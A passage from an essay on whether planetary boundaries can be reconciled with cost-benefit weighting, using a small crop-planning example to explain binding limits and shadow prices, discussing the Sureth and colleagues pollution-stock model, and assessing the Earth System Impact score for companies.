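Weidema and Brandão (2015), in *Ethical perspectives on planetary boundaries and LCIA*, argue that the problem is one of ethics, not just of choosing a formula. They see sustainable development as utilitarian, with people trading some needs against others to do the most good overall. Planetary boundaries belong to a rule-based ethics because they set targets that people must not exceed, and on this view a policy can't follow both approaches.

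Their main example is distance-to-target weighting in LCA, which weights a harm by how far it exceeds its target. They are right that this ignores how much damage the harm does. Nitrogen is at 2.7 times its planetary boundary and carbon dioxide at 1.2 times, so nitrogen gets more than twice the weight, regardless of which does more harm. Measuring carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of 280 ppm instead of from zero raises its ratio to 2.0 and removes most of the difference.

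This is a good argument against turning limits into weights, but a government can instead rule out plans that exceed the limits and choose among the rest by how much good they do. *Interpreting life cycle assessment results for integrated sustainability decision support*, which Brandão co-wrote with Pelletier and Bamber in 2019, makes a similar proposal. Following Herman Daly, it puts keeping the scale of human activity within what nature can bear first, fair distribution second and efficiency third. The scheme allows weights, but not for trading nature's carrying capacity for social or economic gains.

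A utilitarian can also accept a limit because it produces better results than case-by-case judgement. If officials tend to underestimate rare disasters, a fixed limit could do more good than asking them to weigh each case. The conflict that Weidema and Brandão describe remains for people who think a limit must hold even when everyone knows that breaking it would do more good.

They also doubt that it is logically consistent for more than one boundary to constrain people at once. A small example shows that it can be. Suppose a region grows x tonnes of wheat, worth 1 each, and y tonnes of tomatoes, worth 2 each. A tonne of either crop takes one unit of water, and the region has four. Wheat takes one unit of phosphorus per tonne and tomatoes take three, and the region has six:

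- maximize x + 2y
- water: x + y ≤ 4
- phosphorus: x + 3y ≤ 6

Growing only wheat gives 4 tonnes, worth 4, before the water runs out. Growing only tomatoes gives 2 tonnes, also worth 4, before the phosphorus runs out. The best plan is 3 tonnes of wheat and 1 of tomatoes, worth 5, which uses all the water and all the phosphorus.

Several boundaries can limit an economy at the same time because it can change what it produces as well as how much. It would be reasonable to doubt this if an economy could only grow or shrink, since only the tightest boundary would then matter. A region that could grow only wheat, for example, would always run out of water first, and its phosphorus limit would make no difference.

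### How a limit produces a price

With one more unit of water, the region could grow 4.5 tonnes of wheat and half a tonne of tomatoes, worth 5.5 in total, a gain of 0.5. The gain from relaxing a binding limit by one unit is called its shadow price, so the shadow price of water is 0.5. Phosphorus has the same shadow price, because one more unit of it would also raise the value by 0.5.

The region can use these shadow prices to judge a new crop. Suppose a tonne of peppers is worth 3 and takes two units of water and three of phosphorus. At the shadow prices, the inputs total 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so peppers are worth growing. This calculation adds different harms into one total, as an aggregate metric does. It is legitimate here because the weights come from the limits and the region still has to stay within both. The calculation would be meaningless if a farmer used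 the same prices to justify taking a fifth unit of water.

Sureth and colleagues, who include Johan Rockström, extend this approach to harms that build up over time. They look for the path of human activity that maximizes the discounted total of

B(X) − D(Z)

while Z changes each year by X − δZ and never exceeds its limit.

- X is the yearly activity, such as emissions, and B is the benefit people get from it.
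- Z is the accumulated stock of pollution, and D is the damage it does.
- δ is the rate at which nature removes the pollution, which can fall as Z rises.

The shadow price of the limit is zero until Z reaches it and positive afterwards. The price of pollution is positive from the start, because each tonne does damage and may also use up room under the limit that people will want later. If people ignored the damage and nature removed nothing, the best price would rise at the discount rate, so at 3% a year a price of €100 would reach about €440 after 50 years. Counting the damage makes the best price start higher and rise more slowly, so people cut pollution sooner.

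Ordinary cost–benefit analysis is the special case without a binding limit. If the level of pollution it identifies as optimal is below the limit, the limit has no effect. If that level is above the limit, Sureth and colleagues would normally keep the limit, because cost–benefit studies in practice leave out disasters whose probability nobody can estimate.

Weidema and Brandão prefer to include the concern about tipping points in the damage estimate. In theory this could work as well as setting a limit, since damage that rises towards infinity near a limit has the same effect. But economists estimate damage from the moderate changes that people have already experienced, which provide little evidence about what happens near a tipping point. An economist who draws a damage curve that rises steeply at 350 ppm has implicitly chosen 350 ppm as the limit.

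A limit can still reduce people's welfare too much. Sureth and colleagues suggest comparing welfare with and without the limit and calling the difference the cost of precaution. They say political institutions should decide whether that cost is excessive. This approach is close to the safe minimum standard, but with a better estimate of the cost.

### The price of the last spring

In the model, if nature can't repair the damage (δ is zero), the harmful activity has to fall to zero in the long run, or Z will eventually pass any limit. The price of the activity rises to infinity if people can't do without it, but if they have a substitute, the price stops rising once it reaches the cost of the substitute.

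Suppose a rule protects the snail's last spring, and the government could get the same electricity from the lowland dam for an extra €30 million. The shadow price of the rule is then at most €30 million, the amount the government would save by breaking it. If solar panels later reduce the extra cost to €5 million, the shadow price falls to €5 million, though the snail is no less valuable. A shadow price measures the cost of respecting a limit, so someone can accept a finite one and still believe that no sum of money could make up for losing the species.

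A global limit and a local one can also have separate prices. In an extension of the model, Sureth and colleagues give each region its own limit, and polluters pay the global price plus the regional one. A farmer might pay €2 for a kilogram of phosphorus because of the global limit and another €10 because the nearest lake is close to its own limit. A limit on damage to the springs could have a high price even if the world were far from using up its extinction budget.

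### When no option meets every limit

Shadow prices exist only if some plan meets all the limits. Suppose the region's people need food worth 6 to survive. The most they can produce within both limits is 5, so they have to exceed at least one. These are three of the ways to do it:

| Plan | Wheat | Tomatoes | Water used (limit 4) | Phosphorus used (limit 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst excess | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 (20% over) | 7.2 (20% over) |
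| Respect the water limit | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 (33% over) |
| Respect the phosphorus limit | 6 | 0 | 6 (50% over) | 6 |

The limits alone don't show which plan is best. The region has to decide how bad it is to exceed each limit, which brings back the weights that separate limits were meant to avoid. The world is in a similar position, because people have exceeded seven of the nine planetary boundaries and can't return within all of them next year.

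Whether people can reverse the excess seems a better guide than its percentage. If the extra water comes from a reservoir that refills in a wet year, and the extra phosphorus would kill the last population of a fish, the region should exceed the water limit by 50% rather than exceed the phosphorus limit. By the same reasoning, a country choosing between the two dams could accept the lowland dam's larger loss of plant growth for 50 years to avoid losing the snail forever. This is only a presumption, since a large enough temporary harm, such as a famine, could be worse than an extinction. Some temporary excesses also cause permanent losses, as when a few decades of extra warming make an ice sheet collapse.

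When people can return to a limit they have exceeded, they still have to decide how fast to do so. Sureth and colleagues say the best speed depends on how likely it is that people have not yet crossed a tipping point, and on how much they would pay to leave the danger zone. People cannot return to an extinction limit in this way, because a lower extinction rate next year does not bring back the species already lost.

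### The Earth System Impact score

Some researchers have built a single score from planetary boundaries in spite of these problems. The Earth System Impact score is meant for companies and investors who now look only at carbon. Crona, Parlato and colleagues (2023), in *Going beyond carbon*, calculate it for a mine or factory as follows:

score = emissions × climate factor + water use × water factor + land use × land factor

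The climate factor is the same everywhere, while the other two depend on the region and its natural vegetation. The researchers derive the factors with a vegetation model that estimates how changes in climate, land and water affect one another. They scale the results to limits drawn from the planetary boundaries and adjust them for how degraded each region already is.

The score's main strength is that it accounts for the interactions. Clearing tropical forest, for example, also reduces rainfall and warms the climate. Lade, Amellina and colleagues (2025) report in *A prototype Earth System Impact score for businesses and investors* that such effects more than double the impact of deforestation in some tropical forests. When Crona and colleagues tried the score on ten large mining companies, it picked out different sites for action than carbon emissions per unit of revenue would have.

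Adding the three parts is harder to justify. It assumes that using up equal fractions of the climate, water and land limits is equally bad, and it lets a mine offset cleared forest by buying cleaner electricity. The score also doesn't show whether a mine is within its budget. To judge that, an investor would still need a rule for sharing out the limits. Most scores are far below 1 because any one company is small compared with the planet, and Crona and colleagues warn that a small number doesn't mean a negligible impact.

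The factors are also still changing. Gotangco Gonzales, Lade and colleagues (2026) report in *An updated Earth System Impact metric for bridging sub-global pressures* that the effects of deforestation are two to three times as large in the new version as in the earlier one. The update also covers mostly barren land, which the earlier version couldn't model. Crona and colleagues therefore had to leave out 18 of the companies' 201 sites, although they noted that such places can contain fragile ecosystems.

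Investors can reasonably use the score to decide which sites to examine first, especially if they look at the three parts separately. But the score has no term for extinction. If two mines in the same region and vegetation type emit the same amount of carbon and use equal amounts of land and water, they get the same score, even if one destroys the only spring where a snail species lives.
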